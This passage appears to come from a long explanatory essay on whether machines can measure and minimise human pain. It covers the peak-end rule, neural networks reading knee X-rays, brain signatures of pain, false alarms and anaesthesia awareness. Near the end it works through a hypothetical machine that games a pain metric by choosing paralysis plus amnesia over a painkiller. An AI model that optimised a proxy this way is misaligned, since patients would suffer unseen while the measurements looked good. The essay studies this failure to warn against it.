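Remembered discomfort also reflected more than the peak-end rule suggests. It correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst moment, 0.33 with the last three minutes and 0.10 with length. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from research on many kinds of experience. They found that the peak and end together predicted people's later judgements about as well as the overall average did, and that length had almost no effect. A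 robot could therefore use a remembered rating as a rough guide to the pain's intensity and its own clock to measure how long the pain lasted.

The peak and end of an experience predict people's later judgements of it less well after three to seven weeks, according to research described in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. When people judge a whole day, the time-weighted average of how they felt predicts their answer best.

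### Which of the two should a machine reduce?

Suppose the robot takes a pain reading from the man every few minutes. It can stop scraping when the pain is worst, or continue with gentle, unnecessary strokes until it has nearly faded.

| Readings | Total | Worst | Last | Average of worst and last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The robot should stop after the third reading if its goal is to reduce the pain he feels, but continue if its goal is to reduce the pain he remembers.

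The case for reducing felt pain is that the longer session contains all the pain of the shorter one and adds more. As long as readings of 4 and 2 are unpleasant at all, the longer session is worse to experience, even if the numbers on the scale aren't equally spaced. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water.

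But the man may remember the scraping for months. A bad memory can make him dread the next Tuesday or refuse treatment he needs. In the colonoscopy trial, 45% of patients who ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. Since colonoscopies can find cancer early, a better memory could save someone's life. The man might also choose the longer session himself, based on experience.

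His choice could depend on when the robot asks. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had tried both versions would pick the longer one. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors must not add the extra minutes secretly. Patients can't refuse something they don't know about, and the doctor would be using pain as a means rather than accepting it as a side effect. Telling patients might spoil the effect, though the colonoscopy trial didn't test this.

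It seems best for the robot to reduce felt pain and to count later distress as part of it. The gentle strokes add 6 points. If they would spare the man half a point of dread on each of 14 nights, they save 7 and are worth offering to him. If he would have slept soundly anyway, they are just extra pain. A remembered rating then matters because of what the memory does to him, and is not a substitute for the original readings. (A drug that erased the memory would leave those readings unchanged.)

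The robot can often avoid the conflict by numbing the heel. If this changed the readings to 2, 5 and 5, the total would be 12 and the peak-end average would be 5. He would then feel less pain than in either session above and remember the session as no worse than the gentler one.

### Knee X-rays

A single report of pain is unreliable, but thousands of them can reveal things that experts have missed. Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white Americans with the same visible damage. Researchers had often attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021 an American team tested whether the standard way of grading knee damage was missing causes inside the knee.

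Radiologists grade X-rays of arthritic knees from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed in the 1950s on white British patients. The team trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score for the knee from the same X-rays. This score ran from 0 to 100 and combined answers about how often the knee hurt and how much it hurt during activities such as straightening it. The team also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grades, to steer it towards medically meaningful features. They trained it on 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

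Among the test patients, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Between patients whom radiologists had graded the same, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. Between patients with the same network prediction, the gap was 6.1 points, so the predictions accounted for 43%. The predictions also accounted for more than the grades did of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32% against 16%) and the gap between patients with and without a college degree (30% against 8%).

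Even within each racial group, the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did, so its advantage did not come only from recognising Black patients from their X-rays and predicting more pain for them. How much of the racial gap in pain a network explained also depended on the mix of patients it was trained on. Networks trained on a diverse group explained on average 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, but one trained on the same number of patients, none of them Black, explained only 2.3 times as much.

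The result also bears on comparisons between people. A difference in how Black patients use the pain scale can't easily explain the part of the gap that the network found in the knee X-rays. It could still explain some of the remaining 57%, as could stress or damage that X-rays don't show.

The network is much less useful for judging one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grades. A machine that gave everyone the average score would have a typical error of about 16.2 points, and the network's predictions would reduce it only to about

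16.2 × √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 14.8.

So it would be a mistake to use the network to overrule a patient who says her knee hurts. The team also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network relied on.

### Judging pain for the patient

The alternative to trusting patients is usually to trust clinicians, who have their own biases. In 2016 Hoffman, Trawalter, Axt and Oliver linked racial bias in assessing pain to false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Cheek and Shafir described a "thick skin bias" in judgements about people in poverty. Doctors and nurses who judged colonoscopy patients' overall discomfort relied on the worst and last moments and ignored how long the procedure took, the same error the patients made when remembering it.

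Misjudgement can affect treatment. In the knee study, Black patients' odds of receiving knee surgery were about a fifth lower than other patients', and their odds of taking opioids were roughly double. Doctors are more likely to operate on knees with high grades, so a patient whose painful knee looks healthy may get pills instead. The team estimated that the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22% if eligibility required severe pain and a severe network prediction, instead of severe pain and a severe grade. The team called this analysis speculative, and nobody has shown that the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

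Patients notice when clinicians don't believe them. Rachel Martens, a co-author of *Don't tell me, show me*, writes that clinicians often see patients and their carers as unreliable narrators. She recalls a patient who felt they had to use a wheelchair in the emergency department to be taken seriously, although they needed it only occasionally. A machine trained on the staff's notes might learn that people in wheelchairs are in more pain, and so underestimate the pain of patients who walk in.

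### When reports mislead

Disbelief can make people exaggerate, as in the wheelchair example, and rules can also distort their reports. If the robot offers strong painkillers only to people who say 7 or more, a man who wants one will learn to say 7, and a man who is afraid of being kept in hospital will say 3. Even an honest patient may start to say "six" to mean "stop" if the robot stops scraping whenever he says it. The robot can reduce this problem by letting patients ask directly for a painkiller or a pause.

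People also adapt. If a man with ten years of back pain now rates it 4 instead of 7, the pain may have eased, or he may mind it less, or he may have come to call the same pain a 4. The first two are real improvements. The robot could ask him to rate today's pain and last year's together, but he would be rating last year's from memory. It would help to know whether he sleeps better or has resumed activities he had given up.

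Culture can affect how readily people complain and what they count as severe, but it doesn't seem to change everything about the concept of pain. Reuter and Sytsma describe research in which both Americans and South Koreans mostly located referred pain, which people feel away from its source, in the body rather than the mind. Groups that share a concept can still use a rating scale differently. Even so, the knee study is another reason not to correct ratings by group, because some of the apparent difference between groups came from differences in their knees.

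The way the robot asks about pain can also affect the man's answer. "That wasn't too bad, was it?" invites him to agree, particularly if he is polite or depends on the robot for meals. A leading question like this may change only his answer, while a warning that scraping will hurt may increase the pain itself, but the rating can look the same in both cases. The robot could vary its wording and check whether his answers change, or let him set a dial, as the cold-water students did, without commenting on his choice.

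Newborns and people who have lost their speech to dementia can't rate their pain, so a machine has no ratings from them to learn from. It could learn how reports relate to X-rays, faces or other signs in people who can answer, then apply the same relationship to people who can't. This is probably better than ignoring their pain, but dementia may change how people show pain, and the patients couldn't tell the machine if it was wrong.

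## Can brain and body signals measure pain more directly?

When people can't rate their pain, a machine can still record their heartbeat, sweating and brain activity. These recordings are the P in the care robot's formula. They might also help when people can speak but hide or exaggerate their pain. The main candidate measures differ in what they record and in what besides pain affects them.

| Signal | What the equipment records | What else changes it |
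| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Fear, exertion, fever, heart drugs |
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current crosses the skin, which depends on sweat | Surprise, excitement, a warm room |
| Pupil size | Width of the pupil | Light, mental effort, opioid painkillers |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages at the scalp | Drowsiness, blinking, tense face muscles |
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen across the brain, an indirect sign of nerve activity | Head movement, attention, whatever the person is looking at |
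| Implanted electrodes | Voltages inside the brain | Alertness, attention, where the surgeon placed them |

The first three mostly follow arousal, the body's general state of alertness. A wristband can record heart rate and sweating all day, but neither signal separates pain from fear. Treatment can also distort the signals. Opioids shrink the pupils directly, so a dose that didn't relieve the pain in the man's heel could still make his pupils look as if it had.

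### How to build a brain signature

Brain scans contain far more information than a pulse, and researchers have looked for a pattern in them that is specific to pain. *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain* dates the first published prediction of pain from fMRI to 2010 and describes how later teams improved on it. The best-known result is the neurologic pain signature, which Wager, Atlas and colleagues developed from scans of 20 healthy volunteers (*An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, 2013).

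A device heated each volunteer's left forearm for ten seconds at a time, 48 times in all. The team chose four temperatures for each person, one that felt merely warm and three that the person rated 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. The scanner divided the brain into small cubes, and the team kept the cubes in regions that earlier research had linked to pain. A program then gave each cube a weight, so that the weighted activity would predict the volunteers' ratings as well as possible:

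signature response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where a is the activity in a cube and w is its weight. To check that the program had not simply memorised the volunteers, the team trained it on 19 of them, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this for each person. The predictions were off by about one point on average.

Wager and colleagues then tested the signature on new people. In the next table, sensitivity is the share of painful cases the signature identified as painful, and specificity is the share of non-painful cases it identified as not painful.

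| Test | Volunteers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painful heat against warmth, original group | 20 | 95% | 95% |
| Painful heat against warmth, different scanner | 33 | 93% | 93% |
| Painful heat against warmth, threshold fixed in advance | 40 | 85% | 78% |
| Painful heat against a photograph of an ex-partner | 40 | 85% | 73% |

The third row is the fairest guide to how well the signature would work on a new person, because the team reset the threshold for the second group to suit the new scanner. The signature is more accurate when used to tell which of two scans of the same person was taken during greater pain. In the third test, it was right in 93% of these comparisons.

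The volunteers in the last test still felt rejected after a recent break-up. Looking at an ex-partner activates many of the same regions as a burn, so a measure based on overall activity in those regions would not separate the two. The signature mostly distinguished them, and it did not distinguish looking at the ex-partner from looking at a close friend. Both results are successes for a measure of physical pain, but a machine that relied on the signature would not detect the pain of rejection.

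The signature also extends beyond burns. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* found that it resembled scans of people in pain, whether the pain was in their internal organs or elsewhere in the body. The resemblance was consistent but slight, with an average correlation of 0.074. Correlations with patterns for social rejection and negative emotion were about 4 and 12 times weaker, respectively.

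### Placebos and other mismatches

In the second group, the signature correlated more strongly with the volunteers' ratings (0.73) than the temperature of the device did (0.65), so it measures more than heat. But it was also always higher for strong, painless warmth than for mild warmth, so it partly measures how strong a sensation is.

Wager and colleagues tested the signature in a fourth group, of 21 volunteers, using remifentanil, a powerful opioid. At the drug's highest concentration, the signature response fell by 53%. It fell equally whether the volunteers knew they were getting the drug or thought they were getting nothing. Yet in 2012 Atlas and colleagues had reported from the same experiment that knowing about the drug reduced the pain people felt, beyond the drug's own effect.

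Placebos produce the same mismatch. In 2018, Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager pooled individual scans of 603 healthy people from 20 placebo studies. The placebos lowered reported pain by 0.66 standard deviations but the signature response by only 0.08.

Part of a placebo's effect may be only on what people say, but placebos may also reduce pain through brain processes that the signature leaves out. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* provides some support for the second possibility. Volunteers deliberately made painful heat feel better or worse by thinking about it differently. Their ratings changed considerably, but through a different brain system from the one that responded to the heat. If the man's heel hurts less when the robot chats to him about his allotment, the signature may hardly change, and a robot that relied on it would stop chatting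 even though it helped.

A signature also depends on what researchers trained it to predict. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing signatures couldn't predict how much people grimace at painful heat. The team had to train a new one, which had little or no overlap with the others. The brain pattern that predicts people's reports of pain therefore differs from the one that predicts their facial expressions, and we have no more reason to equate one with the pain itself than the other.

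Successful prediction also does not show that a brain area produces pain. *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia* notes that visual cortex activity can be enough to predict acute pain, although the visual cortex receives no direct signals from injured tissue. Activity in the usual pain areas also occurs in people with congenital insensitivity to pain.

### Decoding chronic pain

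All the volunteers above were healthy people whose pain lasted a few seconds. Chronic pain often comes and goes with no stimulus an experimenter could control, and it may involve different brain activity. *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* cites fMRI evidence that the patterns for sustained chronic pain and briefly provoked pain do not overlap. Wager and colleagues said that they had not validated their signature for patients' pain and that it should not yet be used in clinical tests.

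In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) recorded from inside the brain instead. Surgeons implanted electrodes in four people with severe nerve pain, three after a stroke and one after a leg amputation. The electrodes were in the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers often link to the unpleasantness of pain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. For three to six months, the patients went about their lives, rating their pain several times a day and making a brain recording with each rating.

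The team divided each patient's ratings at the median into "high" and "low" pain and trained a separate model for each patient. For the four patients, the best model scored a random high-pain recording above a random low-pain one 67%, 85%, 72% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exact intensity ratings were much harder to predict. For a simple rating from 0 to 10, the best models explained about a tenth of the variation, and the worst were less accurate than always guessing the average.

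"Low" is also relative. The patients' average rating was 7.8, so a patient in a low-pain state could still be in a lot of pain. A robot that gave painkillers only when the model detected high pain could leave a patient at 7 untreated.

Shirvalkar and colleagues applied heat to the patients' skin, and only one patient's model for chronic pain also worked for heat pain. This is further evidence that the two kinds of pain differ in the brain. The researchers warn that their models might track something that rises and falls with pain, such as arousal or attention. If so, implanted electrodes would have the same weakness as a pulse monitor, and they carry much more risk because they require surgery.

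A follow-up study used more electrodes but had similar success. Saal, Khambhati and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*, recorded from dozens of brain areas in six patients over several days. The median patient's model ranked a high-pain recording above a low-pain one 72% of the time, and one patient's model did no better than chance. The useful signals were spread widely through the brain and differed greatly from person to person.

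Surgery may be unnecessary, at least for a patient willing to spend a lot of time in a scanner. Lee, Jo and colleagues, in *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, scanned one person with fibromyalgia 23 times and another 28 times over more than half a year, while they continuously rated their pain. A separate model for each person predicted pain in scans it had not been trained on. The predictions correlated with the two people's ratings at 0.40 and 0.51 minute by minute, and at 0.61 and 0.65 when averaged over a whole session.

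One person's model failed completely when the team used it on the other. A signature of sustained pain that was meant to work for everyone also failed on both of them. A third volunteer completed only 12 sessions, and that person's model did poorly. The models therefore need months of ratings from the person whose pain they predict, so they can't be built for anyone who has never been able to give ratings.

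Other recent work uses equipment that is cheaper or easier to wear. In *闭环脑机接口体系为神经痛诊疗提供全新方案*, 江 and 徐 (2026) report that a hospital team in Shanghai found stronger theta waves, a slow EEG rhythm, at the front of the brain in patients with nerve pain. The waves' strength closely tracked the patients' own pain ratings, and the team built a system that stimulates the brain whenever that strength passes a threshold. 江 and 徐 call this the first clinically validated EEG marker specific to pain. But theta waves also strengthen with drowsiness and mental effort, so the marker would have to distinguish pain from both, as the 2013 signature had to distinguish it from heartbreak.

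Chowdhury, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Individual Pain Sensitivity Using a Novel Cortical Biomarker Signature*, combined an EEG rhythm with a measure of how strongly muscles respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain. They gave 150 healthy people injections that made their jaws sore for days or weeks. Among the 50 people held back for testing, the combined measure ranked a more sensitive person above a less sensitive one 88% of the time. A robot could use this measure to identify patients who need especially gentle handling, but not to detect whether a patient is in pain now.

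Decoded signals may already be helping some patients. In *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, five people received implants that stimulate the brain in response to their own pain signals. They did better than with sham stimulation, and the benefit lasted up to three and a half years. According to Pain News Network's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain*, two participants had serious complications from the surgery. The trial is good evidence that the stimulation works but weaker evidence that the signals measure pain, because it compared the treatment with sham stimulation rather than with real stimulation that ignored the signals.

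### A man who felt pain without the "pain" regions

The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex contribute to the 2013 signature, and many researchers have treated activity there as the emotional side of pain. At 28, a man known as Roger had a viral brain infection that destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. If people needed those regions to mind pain, Roger should not have minded it.

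*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes what happened when researchers put his hand in ice-cold water, four times on separate days. A curtain hid the water, and nobody told him beforehand whether it would be warm or cold. In warm water he reported no pain. In cold water his ratings went to the top of the scale three times and to 8.7 out of 10 the fourth. He shouted "I want it out!" and kept his hand in for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. (The men were much younger on average, so the comparison is rough.)

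His heart rate and skin conductance rose in the cold water and stayed level or fell in the warm water. His face showed some sign of pain only 36% of the time in the cold water, so a camera can miss much of the pain.

Roger was 55 when he took part, so other parts of his brain had had many years to take over from the damaged ones. The researchers accept this, but reply that a region isn't necessary for pain if others can replace it. The case is also awkward for theories that insula damage causes pain asymbolia, in which people report pain but don't mind it. Roger had lost nearly all of his insula on both sides, while Berthier's six patients had damage on only one side.

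A machine using a signature that gives weight to tissue he no longer has could score his pain far too low, whether his brain was always unusual or became so. Nobody knows whether it would, because the cold hurt him so much that he couldn't keep still in the scanner. Wager and colleagues had conceded that a signature could never rule out pain in someone whose brain produces it unusually.

### Why half the alarms could be false

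Suppose engineers build a pain detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is better than the 2013 signature achieved on new people with a fixed threshold. A nursing home uses it for 1,000 checks on residents who can't speak, and the resident is in pain during 100 of those checks.

| | In pain | Not in pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 90 |
| No alarm | 10 | 810 |

Half of the 180 alarms are false, although the detector is right 90% of the time. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

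sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)),

where p is how common pain is among the people checked. If half the residents were in pain, 90% of alarms would be correct. With the signature's results from the third group (85% and 78%) and pain in one check in ten, only 30% would be.

Wager and colleagues' own results show this effect. The signature separated heat from warmth and heat from remembered heat about equally well, but 95% of its positive results were correct in the first comparison and 79% in the second. Painful cases made up half of the first comparison and only about a fifth of the second.

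A detector like this could still be useful. When it doesn't go off, the chance that the resident is in pain falls from 10% to about 1%, and a false alarm only means a short walk for a carer. But if each alarm automatically released an opioid, half the doses would go to people who weren't in pain. The carer also can't check a doubtful alarm by asking the resident.

### Can a measure improve on the reports behind it?

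Nearly all the brain measures above were trained on people's reports or tested against them. If the man says 7 and his scan predicts 3, the main reason to believe the scan is that such scans usually agree with what people say. The scan can't show whether he is exaggerating, has an unusual brain like Roger's, or has a kind of pain that the program never learned to detect.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake in the reports. Suppose the man's ratings vary randomly by about 1.5 points around what he feels. A program that learned from 100 ratings he gave in the same state would average them, and the error in the average would be about

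1.5 / √100 = 0.15,

so its estimate could be more accurate than any one of his answers. But averaging can't correct a consistent error, such as his always saying two points less than he feels.

Thermometers had a similar start. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and later trusted them over those sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in iced water, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer shows a single temperature, and people accept that the sensations were wrong.

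But the thermometer showed only that the hands were wrong about the water's temperature. The water still felt cool to the first hand, and with pain, the feeling is what matters. A defender of brain measures can reply that a person's pain rating is also only evidence of the feeling, and evidence can be corrected.

That seems right, but the correction has to come from evidence other than the scan. Suppose a personal model has matched the man's ratings for months, when he had no reason to misreport his pain. Then he learns that a 7 will get him strong painkillers, and he starts saying 7 while the model still predicts 4. If he sleeps and walks as he did when he used to say 4, the robot can reasonably suspect that his answers have changed more than his pain has. If he has stopped sleeping, the robot should suspect that the model is wrong.

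Someone in the early stages of dementia could help train a personal model that estimates their pain from brain signals while they can still give reliable ratings, although the disease might later change the brain enough to make the model unreliable. Infants can't rate their pain, so *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* used patterns from adult brains to study pain in babies. Babies and adults respond to painful stimuli in broadly similar brain areas, but babies' activity is more evenly spread over both sides, and earlier research found none in their amygdala or orbitofrontal cortex. Anticipation, memory and worry may also affect pain less in infancy. A match with the adult pattern is some evidence that a baby is in pain, in addition to crying and stress hormones, but a poor match would not show that the baby feels no pain.

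In 2017, an IASP task force advised against using brain imaging to support or dispute a person's claim to be in chronic pain, for example in a lawsuit or an insurance case. It recommended using scans to study how pain works. The advice still looks sound, since Lee and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no brain-based measure had yet shown clinical potential as a substitute for patients' reports. Lee and Woo (2026) expect future assessments to combine brain activity with behaviour and what patients say. The care robot shouldn't dismiss the man's complaint just because the signal is weak, but it would have good reason to stop and ask again if the signal were strong after he said "I'm all right."

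## What goes wrong when a machine reduces measured pain?

A carer uses a pain alarm to find out whether someone is in pain. If a machine's makers reward it for keeping the alarm quiet, it can succeed either by relieving the pain or by stopping the pain from setting off the alarm, and it will do whichever is easier.

Suppose a machine can choose among 100 treatments for a wound. For 99 of them, measured pain is within a point of felt pain, and the lowest measurement is 1. The last treatment leaves felt pain at 8 but lowers the measurement to 0. Someone who picked a treatment at random would have a 1% chance of being badly misled by the measure, but a machine that looks for the lowest measurement will pick the bad treatment every time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a good measure to fail once people make it a target. It could happen with pain because some drugs used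 in surgery already hide pain without relieving it.

### A patient who lies still and remembers nothing

Suppose an operation causes a felt pain of 8 out of 10 without anaesthetic. A machine chooses the drugs. It observes the patient's behaviour during the operation, B, and the patient's report afterwards, R, each scored from 0 to 10, and tries to minimise

B + R + side effects.

It can give a painkiller strong enough for surgery, or combine a drug that paralyses the muscles with one that prevents memories from forming.

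| Treatment | B | R | Side effects | Machine's total | Felt pain plus side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Paralysis and amnesia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Painkiller | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine prefers paralysis and amnesia to the painkiller by one point. Giving B and R more weight makes no difference, because both are 0 under either treatment. For the same reason, the machine would learn nothing from a million more operations. Paralysing drugs have risks too, but the machine makes the same mistake whenever it penalises those risks less than the painkiller's. Using only one of the two drugs would reveal the pain, because a patient who was only paralysed would complain afterwards, and one who only lost the memory would struggle during the operation.

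The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978) describes how some doctors in the 1940s made half of this mistake when they mistook curare for a general anaesthetic. Curare paralyses muscles but does not dull sensation. The patients lay quietly through major surgery, then complained that they had felt every cut. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most were infants and small children, until a doctor volunteered to be paralysed with curare and confirmed what the patients had said.

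Dennett then imagined adding a drug that erases all memory of the operation afterwards. Most people would reject this mixture as a substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. But it isn't clear how anyone knows that ordinary anaesthesia is different, since anaesthetists routinely use paralysing drugs and some of their other drugs cause amnesia. One anaesthetist told Dennett that when they suspected a patient had been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine, which impairs memory, "to get us off the hook".

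His answer relies on what the drugs do in the brain. General anaesthetics suppress a brainstem network that keeps the cortex aroused, but curare does not. This is good evidence that anaesthetics do more than paralyse people and make them forget. But amnesia is poor evidence that a patient was unconscious. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes mice that lacked one part of a receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them as much as other mice but did not impair their memory, so a single drug can cause sedation and amnesia through partly separate mechanisms.

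### Answering with one hand

Anaesthetists can test whether a paralysed patient is aware by leaving one hand able to move. In the isolated forearm technique, they inflate a cuff around the arm before giving the paralysing drug, so the drug doesn't reach the hand. They then ask the patient to squeeze, and to squeeze again if in pain.

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) tested whether 260 adults in routine practice would respond to a command just after the anaesthetist had inserted a breathing tube. Twelve (4.6%) did, and five of them signalled pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. A machine that learned only from patients' memories would have scored all 253 of those anaesthetics as successes.

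The rate was higher in younger adults. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues tested 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nearly half of those who responded signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, though one participant remembered the surgery. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in had less than half the odds of responding that other patients had.

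Older studies produced much higher figures. In *Isolated forearm technique* (2018), Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues combined 22 studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) had responded at some point. But the results ranged from no patients in some groups to 29 of 30 in another, many of the anaesthetics were light, and the studies were of low quality. The figures of 5% and 11% are better guides to current practice, although they cover only the minutes around intubation, not the surgery.

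Researchers disagree about what these patients experience. In a published debate, Pandit argued that anaesthesia can produce states between waking and unconsciousness, in which a patient follows a command but is impaired enough for surgery to go ahead. Russell and Wang replied that it is safest to treat any response as awareness.

Pandit's best evidence that these patients aren't in agony is that those with a free hand rarely move it until someone asks, whereas a person in agony would presumably wave. But a drug might take away the initiative to move without taking away the pain. The squeezes don't seem to be mere twitches. When Lennertz's team compared commands with nonsense statements, 13 people responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense. A second squeeze in answer to a question about pain is a report, even from someone heavily drugged. Some of these patients were probably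 in pain, and since an anaesthetist can usually deepen the anaesthetic, it makes sense to act as if they all were.

The paralysing drug may even make the experience worse. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites a large British audit in which accidental awareness occurred in about 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with a paralysing drug and 1 in 136,000 without. Patients found being unable to move more distressing than the pain. Pandit suggests that when the brain sends a command to move, a copy goes to the cortex, which checks whether the movement happened. Under complete paralysis it never does, and the mismatch may rouse the cortex. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that patients who aren't paralysed move as they begin to wake, and the anaesthetist gives them more anaesthetic. If Pandit is right, though,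 the treatment the machine ranks highest could push the patient's distress above 8 while B fell to 0.

Adding a brain signal to the machine's score might not help. Anaesthetists often use a monitor that converts brain waves into a number, with 40 to 60 as the usual target for surgery. In awake volunteers given a paralysing drug, the number fell as low as 44, possibly because the monitor also picks up muscle activity.

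### The fifth vital sign

American hospitals have tried measuring pain more often and rewarding staff for controlling it. In 1996 James Campbell of the American Pain Society proposed that staff record pain regularly alongside the four traditional vital signs, which include pulse and temperature. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* explains that the aim was to stop clinicians from overlooking pain. The Veterans Health Administration adopted the idea in 1999, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued pain standards in 2001. Staff usually recorded a score from 0 to 10.

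A separate survey affected payment. It asked former patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, used the answers as a small part of a formula for paying hospitals. In January 2016, officials quoted by the Quality Reporting Center (2016) called the effect of the pain questions on payment "negligible". The incentive could be stronger for individual doctors, because many hospitals base part of doctors' pay on patients' ratings, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers*.

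Critics say that all this pushed doctors to prescribe too many opioids and so contributed to addiction and overdoses. David Baker, an executive at the Joint Commission, disputes this in *Joint Commission Defends Hospital Pain Standards*. He points out that opioid prescriptions had been rising for ten years before the 2001 standards, which didn't mention opioids or require a pain score of zero. Baker was defending his employer, but the dates suggest that the standards didn't start the rise. The dates are a weaker defense of the wider campaign, because he places any acceleration in prescribing in 1997 and 1998, just after Campbell's proposal.

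Drug companies were also promoting opioids at the time, which makes the effect of pain scores hard to isolate. *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* describes how the companies used the "fifth vital sign" in their marketing and targeted veterans. According to *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*, the industry paid for the Joint Commission's educational material on pain, or people on the industry's payroll wrote it.

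The evidence against the payment scheme is weaker. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* reports that in hospitals whose surgical patients received the least opioid after discharge, 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in hospitals whose surgical patients received the most. So prescribing more did not seem to earn better scores. Doctors may still have believed that it did, and some reported feeling pressure to prescribe for that reason.

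Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) quotes a study in which pain management was the only survey measure that improved under the scheme. That could mean patients got better care, or just that hospitals got better at satisfying them. *Cancer pain assessment and management* notes that many researchers found no improvement in pain treatment from routine scoring.

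The campaign plausibly contributed to opioid harm, mainly by giving doctors and drug companies a reason to treat more pain with opioids. There is little evidence that the hospital payments did. In November 2016, the agency that runs Medicare removed the pain questions from the payment formula, while saying it had "no empirical evidence" that they affected prescribing (CMS, 2016). The survey's new questions asked how often staff talked with patients about their pain and its treatment, so a hospital could score well by discussing pain without relieving it.

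### Why zero pain is the wrong target

A machine shouldn't try to reduce pain to zero, even if it could measure felt pain perfectly. Pain protects people from injuries like those of children with congenital insensitivity to pain. If the care robot numbed the old man's heel permanently, he would walk on the sore, so it is much safer to numb the heel only for the ten minutes of scraping.

Pain relief also has costs, and the last bit of pain may not be worth removing. Suppose each dose of a drug halves a pain of 8 but adds 1.5 points of harm, so that after d doses

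total badness = 8 / 2ᵈ + 1.5d.

| Doses | Pain | Harm from the drug | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

Two doses are best, although they leave some pain. A machine that counted only pain would never stop adding doses. Death would bring the pain to zero, but anaesthetists avoid even the deepest anaesthesia because it is, as Dennett describes it, a near-total shutdown of the central nervous system, close to death.

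A machine scored on pain could also cancel things that are worth some pain, such as the exercises that help a woman climb stairs again after a knee replacement. *Inpatient pain assessment and decision-making in internal medicine and general surgery residents* concludes that doctors should teach patients that "no pain" is not the goal. According to *Cancer pain assessment and management*, the Joint Commission stated in its later standards that numerical scales alone are inadequate and stressed how pain affects what patients can do.

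This reasoning can become an excuse for neglect. Doctors who withheld opiates from newborns in the 1980s also cited the drugs' risks. A machine should therefore estimate the harm from a drug and compare it with the pain, rather than treat any risk as a reason to do nothing.

### When familiar signs come apart

People who are hurt usually wince, complain and remember it afterwards. A machine trained on such cases doesn't need to distinguish between these signs until it encounters a drug that removes some of them but not others. Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering". In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Filan, he explained that concept extrapolation means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its old features no longer occur together.

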